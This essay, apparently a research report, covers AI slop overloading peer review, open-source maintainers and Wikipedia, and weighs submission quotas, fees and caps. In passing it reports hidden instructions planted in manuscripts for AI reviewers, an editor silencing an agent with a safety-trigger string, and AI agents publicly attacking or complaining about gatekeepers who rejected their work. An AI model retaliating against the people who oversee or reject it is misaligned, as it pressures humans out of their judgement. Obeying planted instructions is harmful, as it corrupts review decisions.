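In *Buying the Right to Monitor*, Hakobyan (2026) models this choice. Each potential reviewer can decline, read the paper properly, or accept and submit an AI-written report. Suppose accepting a review takes three units of effort in correspondence and deadlines, and a convincing report earns ten units of credit with the editor. If AI reports earn less than 30 per cent of that credit, submitting one isn't worth the effort, so only conscientious people accept and all of them read the paper. Above 30 per cent, everyone accepts but the less conscientious no longer read the paper, so the editor has more reports but less information.

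So far the invitation data don't fit the first half of this prediction, because reviewers have accepted a smaller share of invitations while AI has improved. Other pressures on reviewers may have outweighed the effect, or a good reputation with an editor may be worth less to them than it is in the model. The second half, that some reviewers stop reading, has more support.

At ICLR 2026, another large machine-learning conference, AI wrote about 21 per cent of the 75,800 reviews in full, or nearly 16,000, and contributed to more than half, according to an estimate that Boos cites. The estimate comes from Pangram's detector, so it has the same limits as the *Organization Science* figures. False alarms are unlikely to explain much of it, since an error rate of one in 1,000 would wrongly flag only about 76 reviews. It is less certain that the detector can distinguish fully AI-written reviews from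 human reviews that AI has rewritten. Boos compares the estimate with 15.8 per cent at ICLR 2024, but that number appears to come from a separate study, so the two don't give a reliable growth rate.

More than 30 per cent of reviews at *Organization Science* show some AI involvement, according to the journal's *More Versus Better, Part III*. Gartenberg and colleagues found that heavily AI-generated reviews covered a narrower range of topics than human ones and focused more on theory and less on data.

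Reviewers' own accounts suggest milder use. In Silverchair's survey, 53 per cent said they used AI for peer review tasks. Bogner and Verdecchia surveyed 120 software-engineering researchers, of whom 70 didn't use AI for reviewing and most of the others used it to improve the wording or tone of their reviews. Only one admitted to having AI draft an entire review, but 20 named AI-generated reviews as a frequent problem in other people's work. Many publishers and conferences forbid reviewers to upload papers to public chatbots, so reviewers have a good reason to understate their use.

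Several findings suggest that overload leads reviewers to use AI, though this is hard to prove. An analysis of machine-learning conferences, cited by Bogner and Verdecchia, found that AI-assisted reviews were more common close to the deadline and among reviewers with little confidence in their judgement. For *Beyond Detection* (2026), Chakravorti, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues interviewed 14 people who had organised AI and human–computer interaction conferences. All of them said peer review was badly strained before generative AI existed. One said that committee members had eight to 15 reviews each for a single conference, and thought this tempted people to use AI. The interviews suggest a plausible motive, but a randomised comparison of reviewers with light and heavy loads would be much stronger evidence.

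AI-written reviews can leave a paper with fewer independent reviewers than it appears to have. If 21 per cent of reviews are fully AI-written and conferences assign reviewers at random, 51 per cent of papers with three reviews will have at least one AI-written review, and 11 per cent will have two or more. When two of the three reviews are AI-written, perhaps only one person has read the paper, and the two AI-written reviews may amount to little more than one opinion because AI systems tend to make the same mistakes.

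AI reviews may also reinforce the cycle that Bergstrom and Gross describe. A study that Boos cites found that AI-assisted reviews raised papers' scores and acceptance rates, which would give authors more reason to submit weak papers. Some authors have also put instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts, in text that human readers can't see. Researchers traced such manuscripts to at least 14 institutions in eight countries.

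AI can also assist reviewers without replacing their judgement. In a randomised study of 20,000 ICLR 2025 reviews, also cited by Boos, reviewers who received AI feedback on their drafts wrote clearer and more useful reports. They still had to read the papers, so this kind of help does not necessarily save time.

Policing AI-generated reviews creates more work. A senior reviewer told Chakravorti and colleagues that conference organisers now expect senior reviewers to make sure that other reviewers' reports aren't AI-generated. Each suspicious report takes time from someone who already has papers to judge, and if a report is worthless, the conference needs another reviewer at short notice.

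## Whether overload moves decisions to one person, and what that person risks

An overloaded group could keep deciding together and let its queue grow, or one member could start clearing the queue alone, so a backlog alone doesn't show who makes the decisions. Even if decisions move to one person, that person may not face a greater risk of retaliation than the group's members did.

### Who closes AI slop

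*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on who decides. Maintainers often rename or label a pull request when they dismiss it as slop, so the researchers searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub repositories for such titles and labels. After removing 173 false matches by hand, they had 1,786 pull requests from 76 repositories. Contributors opened 62 of these in January 2026 and 342 in May.

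Maintainers flagged 97.5 per cent of the pull requests, and bots or the pull requests' authors flagged the rest. Maintainers also closed 90.0 per cent, while bots closed 5.9 per cent and authors closed the remainder. Pull requests closed without being merged took a median of about six hours to close. Only 11 were merged. Authors protested in 4.1 per cent of cases, or about 73 times, by questioning the decision, denying that they had used AI, asking for another chance or lashing out at the maintainers.

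Maintainers gave no reason for closing 439 pull requests, about a quarter of the total. This is the largest category in the table of reasons, but it is far from the majority claimed in the abstract. Two projects, Hugging Face's Transformers (a library for running AI models) and Click (a Python toolkit for command-line programs), account for 339 of the 439 unexplained closures and 42 per cent of all the data. In the other 74 repositories, maintainers left only about one in ten closures unexplained.

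Raskin and colleagues think the silence is consistent with fatigue. They also mention that a project may have a policy of not answering such submissions or may discuss them privately.

The study doesn't record how many people took part in each decision. "Maintainer" is a category in its data, so a closure by one maintainer looks the same as one that three had agreed on. The comment counts provide indirect evidence. The average pull request in the sample has 2.26 comments, or about 0.9 without those from bots and the author. With an average that low, more than half of the pull requests must have had at most one comment from anyone else, so two maintainers can't have discussed them in the thread. They may have talked elsewhere, but when somebody closes a submission within six hours, it's more likely that one person decided alone.

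The sample leaves out slop that projects close without calling it slop and pull requests deleted before the researchers looked, so it can't show what share of all rejections one person makes.

### Whether there were committees to replace

Quick closures would support the claim about overload only if maintainers used to decide more slowly or in larger groups. Raskin and colleagues compare their sample with a 2014 study of 166,884 pull requests in 291 projects, done before AI coding tools existed. Projects typically decided within a day then too, with a similar number of comments. But maintainers merged about 85 per cent of the earlier pull requests and fewer than 1 per cent of the flagged ones. Much of that difference comes from how the researchers chose the sample, because maintainers rarely merge something they have labelled slop.

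Fast decisions with little discussion were therefore normal in open source long before the flood of AI submissions. This suggests instead that AI slop has mostly stopped committees from forming and has seldom dissolved existing ones. A project whose maintainers decide alone may now want committee review for protection, but handling AI submissions takes up the time that review would need. Godot, which requires only one approval and is short of reviewers, looks like an example.

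To tell the two readings apart, someone would have to find projects that required two approvals before 2025 and check whether they have since dropped or bypassed the rule. The closest evidence comes from the private company that He and colleagues studied, where overload took people out of decisions, although AI tools took over some of the reviewing. For volunteer projects, the second reading fits the evidence better.

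### One administrator instead of a discussion

English Wikipedia is a clearer case of decisions moving to one person, because its editors wrote the change into their rules. Deleting an article normally requires consensus after a seven-day discussion, according to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*. In August 2025 the editors agreed on an exception for AI-generated pages, which lets an administrator, an experienced editor with extra powers, delete a qualifying page without waiting for the discussion. The argument for the exception was that people can generate bogus content quickly and editors had no equally quick way to delete it, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*.

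The exception, known as G15, applies to pages that only a language model could plausibly have produced and that apparently had no reasonable human review, according to Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*. Under Wikipedia's criteria for speedy deletion, any editor can request deletion, but only an administrator can carry it out. One person therefore makes the decision, even though two may look at the page.

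Before G15, most suspected AI articles went to a full discussion, because editors could seldom be certain how they had been written. Here the volume of AI text did move decisions from a group to individuals, but the editors made the change openly and restricted it to clear cases. *Again and Again* (Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49, 2026) reports that they have since reworded the rule to cover "Unambiguously LLM-generated pages" and added technical indicators of what counts. It is unclear how many pages administrators have deleted under G15, and therefore how large the shift has been.

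Wikipedia also has a slower procedure for the same problem. Its guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content covers people with a history of adding AI text, as shown, for example, by an administrator's block for it or an agreement among editors on a noticeboard that a clean-up is appropriate. Others can then undo that person's edits without reviewing each one. To remove a whole article, an editor must propose its deletion and wait five days, after which an uninvolved administrator checks that the conditions hold. Any editor can stop the deletion by taking responsibility for the text and checking its sources. Overload evidently doesn't force an organisation to leave everything to one person, at least when it has as many volunteers as Wikipedia.

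### Editors who reject faster

Journal editors could always desk-reject papers alone, so journals didn't need a new rule to move decisions to one person. Gartenberg and colleagues found that editors at *Organization Science* used this power more often on AI-heavy papers. *Generative AI in Publishing* (Yan, Glickman and colleagues, 2026) reports on an August 2026 panel where five current and former editors of statistics and medical journals described their experience.

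Paul Albert, who co-edits *Statistics in Medicine*, said he was seeing more incoherent or unsuitable papers and had become more likely to reject them quickly. He couldn't say whether AI was the cause, and he accepted that an editor who rejects papers quickly may turn away strong work that a specialist would have recognised. Lan Wang, a former co-editor of the *Annals of Statistics*, said she invited about five people to get two reviews. She suggested that associate editors do more of the initial assessment so that fewer papers need outside reviewers. A single editor would then make more of the rejections that now follow review by several people.

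Minge Xie, another editor on the panel, described the opposite effect. Careful authors can use AI to improve their presentation, which makes their papers harder to reject at first sight, so more papers go on to associate editors. These are the impressions of a few editors, none of whom gave rejection rates, but both effects could plausibly occur at once. An overloaded editor can decide alone only on papers whose weakness shows quickly. If AI makes weak papers look better, the editor has to pass more of them to other people, which increases the group's load again.

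### How often a gatekeeper's name appears

If a project makes n rejections a year, shares them equally among m gatekeepers and puts k names on each, every gatekeeper's name appears nk/m times. With 100 rejections and five gatekeepers, each name appears 20 times if one person signs each rejection and 60 times if three people do. By this count, gatekeepers are three times as exposed when committees of three sign the rejections as when individuals do.

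The count is misleading if each attacker goes after only one person. Let r be the share of rejections that provoke an attack, and suppose that the attacker picks one of the k names at random. Each appearance of a name then carries a risk of r/k, and the number of attacks a gatekeeper can expect in a year is

(nk/m) × (r/k) = nr/m

Putting more names on each rejection doesn't change the risk to each gatekeeper. A committee member signs more rejections but shares the risk of each with the other signatories, and these effects cancel exactly. At an invented rate of one attack per 1,000 rejections, each of the five gatekeepers can expect 0.02 attacks a year, or one every 50 years, whether each decision carries one name or three.

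If the attacker goes after everyone named, the risk per appearance is r and each gatekeeper's expected number of attacks is nkr/m. With three names, that number rises to 0.06. This assumption may fit AI agents better than human attackers, since extra research takes an agent so little effort.

The group could also stop sharing the work, with one person making all 100 rejections. The table compares this third possibility with the other two.

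| 100 rejections, five gatekeepers, one attack per 1,000 rejections (invented figures) | Times a person's name appears | Expected attacks on that person if each attacker picks one target | If each attacker picks everyone named |
|---|---|---|---|
| One name on each, work shared equally | 20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Three names on each, work shared equally | 60 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| One person makes every rejection | 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

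Single-person decisions therefore don't put anyone at greater risk as long as the gatekeepers take equal shares. A person's risk rises when they do most of the rejecting, as happens when a project appoints a regular screener. If a screener makes 82 of the 100 rejections (the share in the earlier screening example) and committees of three drawn evenly from all five people make the other 18, the screener can expect about 0.086 attacks a year and each colleague about 0.004, assuming one target per attack. That makes the screener's risk about 24 times as high. Overload also raises the number of rejections, n, which increases everyone's risk even if the group keeps sharing them.

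Nobody knows the value of r for serious attacks. For milder reactions, Raskin and colleagues found a protest rate of 4.1 per cent, which gives a rough idea. At that rate, 100 rejections a year would lead to about four protests, or 0.8 per gatekeeper. A dissatisfied author on GitHub can usually see who closed the pull request, as the site failed to show this in only nine cases in the sample.

A group can therefore protect its members by hiding their names, lowering r, or making pressure useless. Adding signatures does none of these by itself. If attackers go after everyone named, r has to fall by more than two thirds before three members are safer signing every decision together than each signing a third of the decisions alone. It might fall somewhat, but a fall that large is a lot to assume without measurements. Making pressure useless deters only attackers who want the decision reversed,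 not those who just want revenge.

### An agent's complaint on Wikipedia

The calculation's least realistic assumption is probably that attackers choose among the names at random. In the matplotlib case, the agent targeted the person who had closed its pull request. A milder dispute on Wikipedia shows that the person who signs a decision isn't always the target.

The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes an account of that name that began editing in March 2026. The account belonged to an AI agent built with Anthropic's model Claude and the OpenClaw software. Volunteers recognised its articles as AI-generated, and the agent confirmed that it was an AI. One editor silenced the agent for some days by posting a string of characters designed to trigger Claude's safety features. Another editor blocked the account.

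The editor who had blocked the agent later asked on its talk page what its purpose had been. The agent answered at length, and an editor posted the string again, this time without effect. The agent then wrote a complaint accusing that editor of harassment and of using a slur for robots. The block kept it from filing the complaint formally, so it asked uninvolved editors to consider doing so on its behalf. It lost access to the talk page and moved to its own blog. *The Interrogation* (TomWikiAssist, 2026), posted there, named the administrator who had blocked the agent but called the block itself "fair". The post objected to the later questions about who ran the agent and whether anyone had told it to edit.

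Both grievances were about how people treated the agent after it was discovered, and the editor it accused of misconduct hadn't made the decision to block it, so an unsigned block would have changed little. In a committee, the member who explains the decision and answers replies may likewise attract most of the hostility, however many colleagues voted. As in the matplotlib case, it is unclear how much of this the agent did on its own initiative. Its operator said he might have suggested that it write about the episode, according to Particle.news' *Wikipedia Blocks AI Agent as Editors Enforce New Ban on LLM-Written Text*.

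### Slow review as a means of pressure

An attacker can use a backlog to put pressure on a gatekeeper. The best-known example is the campaign against XZ Utils, a set of data-compression tools that most Linux systems include. It took place before AI agents could do such things, and people presumably ran it.

Lasse Collin had maintained XZ Utils for years, largely alone. In 2022, several accounts complained on the public mailing list that patches were waiting too long, and pressed him to bring in another maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded them that the project was an unpaid hobby. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had been sending useful patches since 2021 and gradually gained a maintainer's powers. In early 2024, two releases prepared under that name contained a back door that could have given its makers access to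 a great many servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it that March because remote logins on his test system had become slightly slower. Many people who have studied the messages believe the complaining accounts were part of the same operation, though nobody has publicly proved who was behind any of the accounts.

The complaints were effective because they were partly true. Reviews were slow, and one tired person was responsible for them. With a committee, the project would have had someone else to answer the messages, but a committee that had fallen behind would have been open to the same accusation. AI slop can slow any project enough to make such complaints partly true. AISI's test, with its invented online identities, suggests that software can now also produce complaints that seem to come from many people.

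A rule requiring two approvals would have been a poor defence for XZ Utils. At first the project had no second maintainer to approve changes. Once Jia Tan became a maintainer, one of the two approvals would have come from the attacker, and Collin alone would again have had to notice anything wrong. An overloaded project that needs more reviewers to decide as a group is under pressure to accept whoever offers, and committee review protects it only if it has time to find out who its new members are.

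### The OpenReview leak

Anonymous committees have a different weakness, because their members' names can leak, as happened at the conference ICLR in November 2025. ICLR runs its peer review on OpenReview, a website that stores the names of reviewers and authors but hides them from each other during review. On 27 November, ICLR learned of a bug that let outsiders retrieve the names. OpenReview fixed it in about an hour, but someone had already collected the details of more than 10,000 papers, 45 per cent of the conference's total, and was circulating them. The next morning the organisers found that one person had posted public comments identifying the reviewers of 600 papers.

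The organisers saw signs that authors and reviewers might be colluding, and found that outsiders were harassing, intimidating and trying to bribe reviewers. In a later account, ICLR (2026) wrote that the threats and harassment had made reviewers feel pressured to change their scores. Neither account mentions an AI agent. The reviewers had worked in groups, usually several to a paper, but people still singled reviewers out after a bug revealed thousands of their names at once.

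ICLR considered starting again with new reviewers but decided that the load would be unreasonable. It had received 76,139 reviews, and on the earlier assumption of two hours each, replacing them all would have taken about 152,000 hours. It chose a cheaper remedy:

1. It froze the discussion between authors and reviewers.
2. It restored every review and score to its state before the discussion began.
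3. It gave every paper a new area chair, the senior reviewer who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision.
4. It asked the new area chairs to read the discussion so far and judge how it would have ended, and gave them until 6 January to do so.

The organisers don't say how many extra hours this took. If the new area chairs needed one extra hour for each of the 13,763 papers that eventually received a decision, the total would be about 14,000 hours, less than a tenth of the time a restart would take. At three hours a paper, it would be slightly more than a quarter. But the work fell on a much smaller group than the 18,054 reviewers. ICLR let area chairs ask for a lighter load and recruited emergency replacements.

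The remedy restored anonymity, because attackers no longer knew which area chair to approach. Restoring the old scores also undid the effect of any pressure already put on reviewers. But the remedy moved part of the decision from a discussion among several people to the judgement of one. ICLR chose it over a restart because it needed fewer reviewer hours. The organisers softened this shift by placing area chairs in groups of three and encouraging them to consult each other on difficult papers. They report that the relation between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to earlier years. That is reassuring about the conference as a whole, but completed discussions could still have changed the decisions on many papers.

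The same leak did little harm at ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for conferences on language technology. Its *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) reports that nearly all reviews were final when the leak happened, and that only a small number of very late third reviews could have been influenced. A threat can't change a review that is already final, so a slower committee gives attackers more time to influence its reviewers. As in the earlier quorum example, much of that time may be spent waiting for one last reviewer, whose review can settle the decision if the others disagree.

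Finishing a review early protects the decision more than it protects the people involved, because a rejected author can still take revenge on a reviewer whose name has leaked, even months after the reviewer submitted the report.

### Whether fear has changed decisions

Fear of retaliation can affect decisions even when no attack occurs. A maintainer who expects trouble might merge a poor pull request, leave it for a colleague, or close it without comment to give an agent less to quote. The reviewers at ICLR felt this sort of pressure from people rather than agents. We don't know how many changed a score because of it, and the organisers removed the effect from the results by restoring the earlier scores.

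None of these examples documents a gatekeeper changing a decision out of fear of an AI agent. Shambaugh left the pull request closed, and the maintainer whom AISI's agent approached refused to approve its code. *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administrator named in TomWikiAssist's post proposed the stricter guideline against AI-written articles that Wikipedia adopted in March 2026. The proposal may have come before the post, so it can't prove that the post had no effect, but there is no sign that the administrator backed down.

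These cases became public partly because the gatekeepers stood firm or wrote about what had happened. A maintainer who gives in leaves only a merged pull request, which looks like any other. Raskin and colleagues studied submissions that maintainers had already labelled as slop, so their sample would miss most of those that maintainers were afraid to reject. The 439 unexplained closures don't show whether fear played a part either, because a maintainer who was frightened, tired or following a policy of silence would leave the same record.

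Researchers could look for an effect by comparing how often the same maintainers closed pull requests from known agent accounts before and after the matplotlib attack in February 2026. The quality of submissions changed over the same months, so researchers would also need to ask the maintainers directly, preferably in an anonymous survey.

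## Limits on how much can be submitted

Limiting submissions could help both an overloaded committee and an exposed individual, because there would be less to read and fewer rejections to sign. In 2026, arXiv, several journals and GitHub introduced or tightened such limits.

### Author quotas

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has accepted no more than two papers a month from any one submitter. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that volunteer moderators used to restrict only people who submitted far more than anyone could plausibly write, and that AI has made it unclear how much one person can plausibly write. In September arXiv received 40,363 submissions, almost twice as many as two years earlier, and they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris calls the quota a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

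Steve Lawford, in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, describes similar rules at several journals.

| | Limit | Whose allowance a paper uses |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Two a month, and three under consideration at once | The person who uploads it |
| *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* | Annual quota since 1 July 2026 | The authors', under a formula designed for co-authored papers |
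| *The Accounting Review* | Eight first-round submissions in any 24 months | Each author's |
| *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* | Three a year from January 2027, with at most two desk rejections (pilot since July 2026) | Every listed author's |

ArXiv's quota allows 24 papers a year, so it affects only very prolific submitters. These may be the right people to restrict. The Insider, a Russian news site, quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small share of authors submit many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. Rejected papers count towards the quota because moderators have to look at those too.

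Suppose five in every 100 submitters upload six papers a month and the rest upload one. A limit of two cuts the total by 16 per cent, from 125 papers to 105. But if the prolific five get co-authors to upload their other papers, the total doesn't fall at all. The astronomer who blogs as telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do this. *The Accounting Review* and the public administration journal prevent it by counting each paper towards its authors' limits, whoever uploads it. However, a student may then be unable to submit joint work because a supervisor has used up the year's allowance.

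In October, the first month of the quota, arXiv received 42,000 new papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4 per cent more than in September, close to the average growth of about 3 per cent a month over the previous two years, so the quota had no visible effect on the total. It may have changed who submitted, however, and one month can't show what would have happened without it.

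Lawford reports that *California Management Review*, which has longer experience with caps, introduced submission fees on 1 September 2026 because its caps had proved insufficient.

When a submission system turns away an author's third paper, no editor has to sign the refusal, but editors still have to decide on papers within the quota. At the public administration journal, an author with two desk rejections apparently can't submit again that year. Each desk rejection therefore harms the author more than it did before the quota, which could increase resentment towards the editor who signed it.

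### Authors choosing their best work

Lawford argues that a quota can also raise the quality of the papers a journal receives. An author with more papers than allowed submissions will send the ones most likely to succeed. The journal then benefits from what the author knows about the papers, without having to judge quality or detect AI itself.

In the mathematical version, an author has M papers ready and may submit K of them. If the papers' values are spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1, the average value of those submitted is, in expectation,

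1 − (K + 1) ÷ (2 × (M + 1))

If an author has four papers and may submit two, the submitted papers have an average value of 0.70. If AI helps the author produce ten papers, the journal still receives two, and their average value rises to 0.86. Without a quota, the journal would receive all ten, with an average value of 0.50.

This argument depends on several conditions:

- Authors can rank their own papers. If their rankings are pure guesswork, the quota limits the number of papers but doesn't improve them.
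- They can't use anyone else's allowance.
- They have all the papers ready when they choose. Someone who finishes papers one at a time may spend the allowance before writing the best one, so the gain is smaller.
- Producing more papers doesn't make each one worse. An author who spreads the same effort over ten papers may not have a single one as good as the best of four.

There is some evidence for the first condition. In one study that Lawford cites, authors' rankings of their own papers at the machine-learning conference ICML predicted later citations better than the reviewers' scores did. In another, authors at a large computer science conference gave their papers a median 70 per cent chance of acceptance, but only about 25 per cent were accepted. Authors seem to know which of their papers is best, but not how good it is, and a quota requires them only to rank their papers. Both results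 may have little bearing on somebody who has an AI agent write ten papers and reads none of them.

A quota also gives strong and weak authors the same number of submissions. Under a limit of two, someone with five excellent papers can send no more than someone with ten poor ones. A fee is more flexible in this respect.

### Submission fees

In July 2026, 113 of the 500 highest-ranked economics journals that accept unsolicited papers charged a submission fee, typically around $143 (Fourie, 2026, *The Price of Submission*). Of the top 50 journals, 68 per cent charged a fee, compared with only one journal in the bottom 50.

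In Fourie's model, an author compares submitting to one journal with going straight to the next one down. If we ignore the discounting of future rewards, the author submits when

chance of acceptance × (value of publishing here − value of going to the next journal) − cost of waiting ≥ fee

Suppose publishing in the journal is worth $10,000 to the author, going to the next journal is worth $6,000, and the chance of acceptance is 10 per cent. Submitting is then worth $400 before counting the cost of waiting. If waiting for a decision costs the author $250, that leaves $150, so a fee of $143 is still worth paying but a fee of $200 isn't.

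Waiting therefore deters some submissions, as a fee would, so a slow journal can discourage the same number with a smaller fee. But delays and fees may deter different people. A researcher who needs publications to get a job suffers from a delay, while the operator of an AI agent may hardly notice it, so a long backlog could deter conscientious authors more than careless ones.

An author put off by the $200 fee may send the paper to another journal, where reviewers have to read it. Fourie illustrates this with a chain of five journals. If each attempt leads to another half the time, the average paper is submitted 1.94 times. If authors never give up, it is submitted five times. A fee at the first journal alone may just move the reviewing elsewhere. If fees at every journal lowered the chance of another attempt from 50 to 40 per cent, the average would fall to 1.65 submissions, a saving of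 15 per cent. Reviewers as a whole save time only if authors stop trying, try fewer journals or choose journals that ask for fewer reviews. No data yet show which of these authors do.

Fees can also pay for reviewing. If half of all submissions reach reviewers and each of those gets three reviews, a $143 fee raises about $95 per review, or $48 an hour for a two-hour review. Fourie found only ten journals that reported paying reviewers, and nobody knows how much extra reviewing this sum would buy.

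The strongest objection to fees concerns authors who can't afford them. A fee selects the papers whose authors will pay the most to submit them, and these may not be the best papers. In Lawford's model, this problem can get worse as papers become easier to produce. Suppose every author has eight papers, the journal can review an average of two per author, and any given fee is twice as burdensome for the poorer half of authors as for the richer half. A fee high enough to bring submissions down to that level excludes the poorer half, while the richer authors submit four papers each. With a quota of two papers per author, everyone can take part, and if both halves write equally good papers, the average value of the submitted papers is 0.83, compared with 0.75 under the fee.

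Waivers reduce this problem but don't remove it. In Fourie's census, 88 journals offered them to authors in low-income countries and 18 had a student rate. An unfunded author in a rich country may qualify for neither. Letting authors pay later, whatever the decision, helps those who don't have the money when they submit, but a later refund doesn't. Charging only for accepted papers is easier on authors but gives them much less reason to hold back weak ones.

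When the fee deters an author from submitting, nobody has to sign a rejection. Authors who pay and are then rejected may feel more aggrieved than they would have without a fee, although there is no evidence either way.

### GitHub's controls

GitHub doesn't charge for pull requests, but it has given maintainers several ways to refuse them. In February 2026 it began letting them turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, the people a project has already given special access. Help Net Security's *Open-source collaboration is growing worldwide and putting pressure on maintainers* (2026) reports that GitHub later added the same options for issues.

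A milder control followed in June, when maintainers became able to cap how many pull requests each person without permission to change the code can have open in a project at once. Someone who reaches the cap has to close a pull request or get one merged before opening another (GitHub, 2026). Drafts don't count towards the cap, and maintainers can exempt trusted contributors. Since August, organisations have been able to set one cap for all their projects, according to GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026).

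The cap limits how many pull requests an account can have open at once. By Little's law, the account's maximum sending rate is the cap divided by the average time each pull request stays open. If a project takes a week to answer, an account with a cap of two can send two a week. If maintainers close slop after six hours, the median that Raskin and colleagues found, the same account can send about eight a day. The cap therefore helps projects that have already fallen behind more than those that reject quickly. ArXiv's quota doesn't have this weakness, because a rejected paper still counts toward the monthly limit.

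The cap also does not apply to people who already have permission to change the code. Afroz and colleagues traced about 95 per cent of the extra pull requests in 2025 to recurring contributors, some of whom probably have that permission. If so, much of the growth would continue under any cap.

The published evidence that caps work consists mainly of testimonials. *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* (Moraes and Wolf, 2026) quotes Nicholas Tindle, a maintainer of the AI project AutoGPT, who says he is more willing to look at a submission when he knows its author hasn't just opened five to ten pieces of slop. It also quotes Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a tool for installing software, who says the project can still accept outside work while its maintainers contribute more. GitHub selected these statements for an article about its own product. They are believable, and Tindle's suggests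 that caps could increase the time reviewers are willing to give. But nobody appears to have published counts of pull requests or reviewer hours before and after a project introduced a cap.

### Closing a project to outsiders

Danjou reports in *GitHub Is Thinking About Killing Pull Requests* that Steve Ruiz, who created tldraw and closed it to outside pull requests, asked why he would want other people to write code if writing it has become the easy part. On this view, outsiders can still contribute ideas or bug reports, and the maintainers can have their own AI agents write the code.

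Reading those ideas and reports still takes work. Flue, a toolkit for building AI agents, also closes all outside pull requests (MacManus, 2026, *PRs NOT Welcome*). It turns bug reports and proposed fixes into issues, and feature requests into discussions. The maintainers no longer have to judge strangers' code, but a person or program has to read the issues. People can still flood such a project with issues, unless the project restricts those as well.

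Closing a project to outsiders excludes good contributors along with bad ones, but they all get the same message, so a refusal isn't a judgment of the person or the code.

Mozilla has chosen a compromise for Firefox. Root.cz's *Mozilla zpřísnila pravidla pro přispívání do Firefoxu* reports that since mid-November 2026 contributors have had to ask to work on a bug and wait for confirmation before sending a fix. Answering a request usually takes much less time than reading a finished change, and it stops people from doing work that nobody wants. However, a maintainer still has to say yes or no, so they are still exposed, but at an earlier stage. The rule also exempts tasks marked as good first bugs. Matplotlib's issue was one of these, so under Mozilla's rule an agent like MJ Rathbun could have submitted its code without asking.

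### Vouching and newcomers

Mitchell Hashimoto, the developer of the terminal program Ghostty, has built a system called Vouch. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* says the system requires trusted maintainers to vouch for contributors before they can take part. Ghostty now takes contributions by invitation. According to Danjou, it also permanently bans people who send it bad AI-generated code and puts them on a public list that other projects can use.

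Vouching screens people instead of submissions. This saves time when someone sends many pull requests, but assessing a person who will send only one may take as long as reading the code. No maintainer has to put their name to the automatic refusal of strangers. However, a maintainer who declines a request to vouch has made a decision about a person, which may cause more offence than closing a pull request. A public list of offenders carries the same risk, and a mistaken entry could count against someone in other projects too.

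A good record does not guarantee good intentions either. Chiang (2026) points out in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that the malicious releases of XZ Utils and those of the Shai-Hulud worm came from accounts that people already trusted. Chiang concludes that limits help with volume but not with trust, and that projects still lack reviewers and proper control of permissions. Vouching could make this problem worse if maintainers read a vouched contributor's code less carefully.

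The harm from limits based on who the sender is falls mostly on newcomers. Based on figures from Afroz and colleagues, blocking all one-time contributors in 2025 would have removed less than 6 per cent of submissions, and about 41 per cent of those would have been good enough to merge. The sample covers projects that welcome newcomers, so the loss may be smaller elsewhere. The figures also leave out the future work of people who would have come back.

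GitHub's caps are gentler, because a newcomer can still send something. In October 2026 GitHub also let maintainers exempt people whose accounts are old enough or who have enough merged pull requests in the project, according to Pipeline Mag's *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026), an AI-generated article. This leaves mainly newcomers under the cap. Ashley Wolf, who runs GitHub's open-source programmes, acknowledges that restrictions can affect well-meaning first-time contributors most and says GitHub made them optional for this reason.

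Some maintainers already judged submissions by who sent them before these exemptions existed. Pipeline Mag counts 94 closures in Raskin and colleagues' data that cited the submitter's profile, and another 171 that said only that the pull request looked AI-generated. Another 200 cited faults that anyone could check in the pull request itself, such as a failed build or duplicated work. Checking for such faults treats newcomers and regulars alike, but a person or program has to do it after the submission arrives.

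### One operator with many accounts

Quotas and caps apply per person or per account, but one operator of AI agents can create many accounts, just as people banned by curl could open new ones.

An operator with ten accounts, each capped at two open pull requests, can keep 20 open. The three-reader group in the earlier example can decide 13.3 a week. Each time it closes one, the operator can send another, so a single operator could take up all of the group's 20 weekly hours. The cap would still keep this operator's backlog from growing past 20. A monthly quota like arXiv's would limit ten accounts to 20 papers a month, however quickly the moderators rejected them.

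An account-age requirement delays an operator only the first time, because they can create accounts now and use them later. A requirement for previously merged work is harder to get around, since each account needs at least one accepted submission, but checking those submissions takes up the reviewer time that the limit was meant to save.

Quotas may work better for papers than for code, because most researchers who submit too much do so to advance their careers, and a paper under an invented name does nothing for that. An operator who wants to test an agent or cause trouble doesn't need the credit, so this doesn't deter them from using invented names.

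Unlike the other limits, fees can't be avoided by opening more accounts, because using ten accounts costs ten times as much as using one. But fees are also the limit most likely to exclude people without money, and volunteer software projects could hardly charge someone for offering to fix a bug. Letting authors pay later would make fees fairer, but operators could then avoid paying by abandoning accounts that owe money.

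### Refusals that nobody signs

Automatic limits reduce the number of rejections people have to make. In the earlier calculation, five gatekeepers shared 100 rejections a year, and each could expect 0.02 attacks. If a limit stops 40 of those submissions first, that figure falls to 0.012. For a single screener handling all the rejections, it falls from 0.10 to 0.06. This assumes that the remaining submitters are no more likely to retaliate than those stopped by the limit.

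Publishing a rule is not enough. Matplotlib already banned agents, and the agent MJ Rathbun still attacked Shambaugh for closing its pull request. Caps and quotas wouldn't have stopped it either, because it needed only one pull request. Requiring contributors to be vouched for, or accepting pull requests only from collaborators, would have stopped it, but would also have shut out the beginners for whom Shambaugh had written up the task.

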